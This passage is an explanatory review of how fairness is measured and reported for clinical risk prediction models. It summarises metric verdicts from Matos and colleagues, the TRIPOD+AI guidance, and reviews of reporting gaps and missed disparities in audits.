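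The combined groups had the largest gaps but the weakest evidence. Some contained only 30 to 45 patients, and the smallest group for income and race had fewer than one ill patient on average. The calculated limit was 298 points, although no gap can exceed 100. The researchers did not test these gaps for significance and do not present them as findings.

The researchers also built a check for whether a disparity came from the model or from errors in the recorded outcome. It was right in all 144 cases where its assumptions held. When they gave it the wrong list of variables that stand in for group membership, it missed all 48 faulty models and gave no warning. A hospital that uses an automatic tool to explain a disparity could therefore get a wrong explanation without knowing it.

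### Which measures to report

Matos and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and gave a verdict on each of the 63 metrics they found (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). These are their verdicts on the main ones.

| Measure | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal AUROC | Recommended | Together with a measure of calibration |
| Conditional demographic parity | Recommended | If the permitted factor does not interact with the protected attribute |
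| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | With a clear clinical rationale |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | If flagging rates matter and the groups have the same risk |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Together with the false positive rate |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Together with the same comparison for unflagged patients |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | With a calibration plot for each group and a measure such as AUROC |
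| Lowest sensitivity in any group | Use with caution | One small group can determine the result |
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine two error rates |
| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable for now | Too little clinical validation |
| Equal overall accuracy | Inadvisable | Treats missed cases and false alarms alike |

Some of these verdicts are less severe than they look. The objection to equalized odds is mainly to summarising two error rates in one figure, and researchers can still report them separately. The verdict on cross-group AUROC reflects a lack of research and does not mean the measure is wrong.

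The review also found that studies rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics and mostly look at one attribute at a time. Both problems make it hard to judge whether a reported gap is real.

An earlier version, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), reports 62 metrics in 41 studies and gives the team's full advice. The team recommends that researchers report discrimination, calibration and clinical benefit for each group, and show calibration plots and decision curves separately. Researchers should also explain every fairness choice and involve patients and clinicians in deciding what counts as fair.

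The most important measure depends on what the score is for. *KAISEN* suggests comparing missed cases for readmission models, since a missed patient goes home without support, and comparing missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms for sepsis alerts. For predictions of death in hospital, it puts calibration first, because doctors may use the predicted risk itself when discussing how to continue treatment.

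Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline, researchers should describe known health inequalities, say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across groups, and explain anything they did to make the model fairer. They should also report performance estimates with confidence intervals for important subgroups. The guideline does not prescribe a fairness metric. This is sensible because the right choice depends heavily on the decision, but it means that researchers can follow the guideline and still choose the comparison that makes their model look best.

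### What researchers do report

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree et al., 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Six of the cardiovascular papers and two of the COVID-19 papers used separate models for women and men, but none used separate models by race or ethnicity. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from one racial or ethnic group.

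The figure of zero partly depends on what counts as a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues note that comparisons of performance between groups, such as the AUROC for women and men, were "somewhat common". Matos and colleagues would count that comparison as a fairness metric. The reviewed papers did not discuss what the differences meant for patients. The search dates from November 2023, before TRIPOD+AI appeared, so it can't show whether the guideline has changed anything.

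Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found similar gaps in research that does address fairness. The studies concentrated on a few attributes, mostly looked at equal performance between groups, and seldom involved clinicians in improving fairness.

Audits can miss disparities when they leave out some groups or check a model only once. Matos and colleagues describe an evaluation of a commercial score used to warn that hospital patients are getting worse. Its AUROC was at least as good for most groups as for the reference group, but it was 7% lower for patients of unknown ethnicity, whom many audits drop. They also cite a study of surgical patients at American veterans' hospitals, in which researchers built a model on 2013 data and followed it for ten years. The model's accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell more for Black patients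 than for white patients, so a single check at the start would have missed much of the gap.
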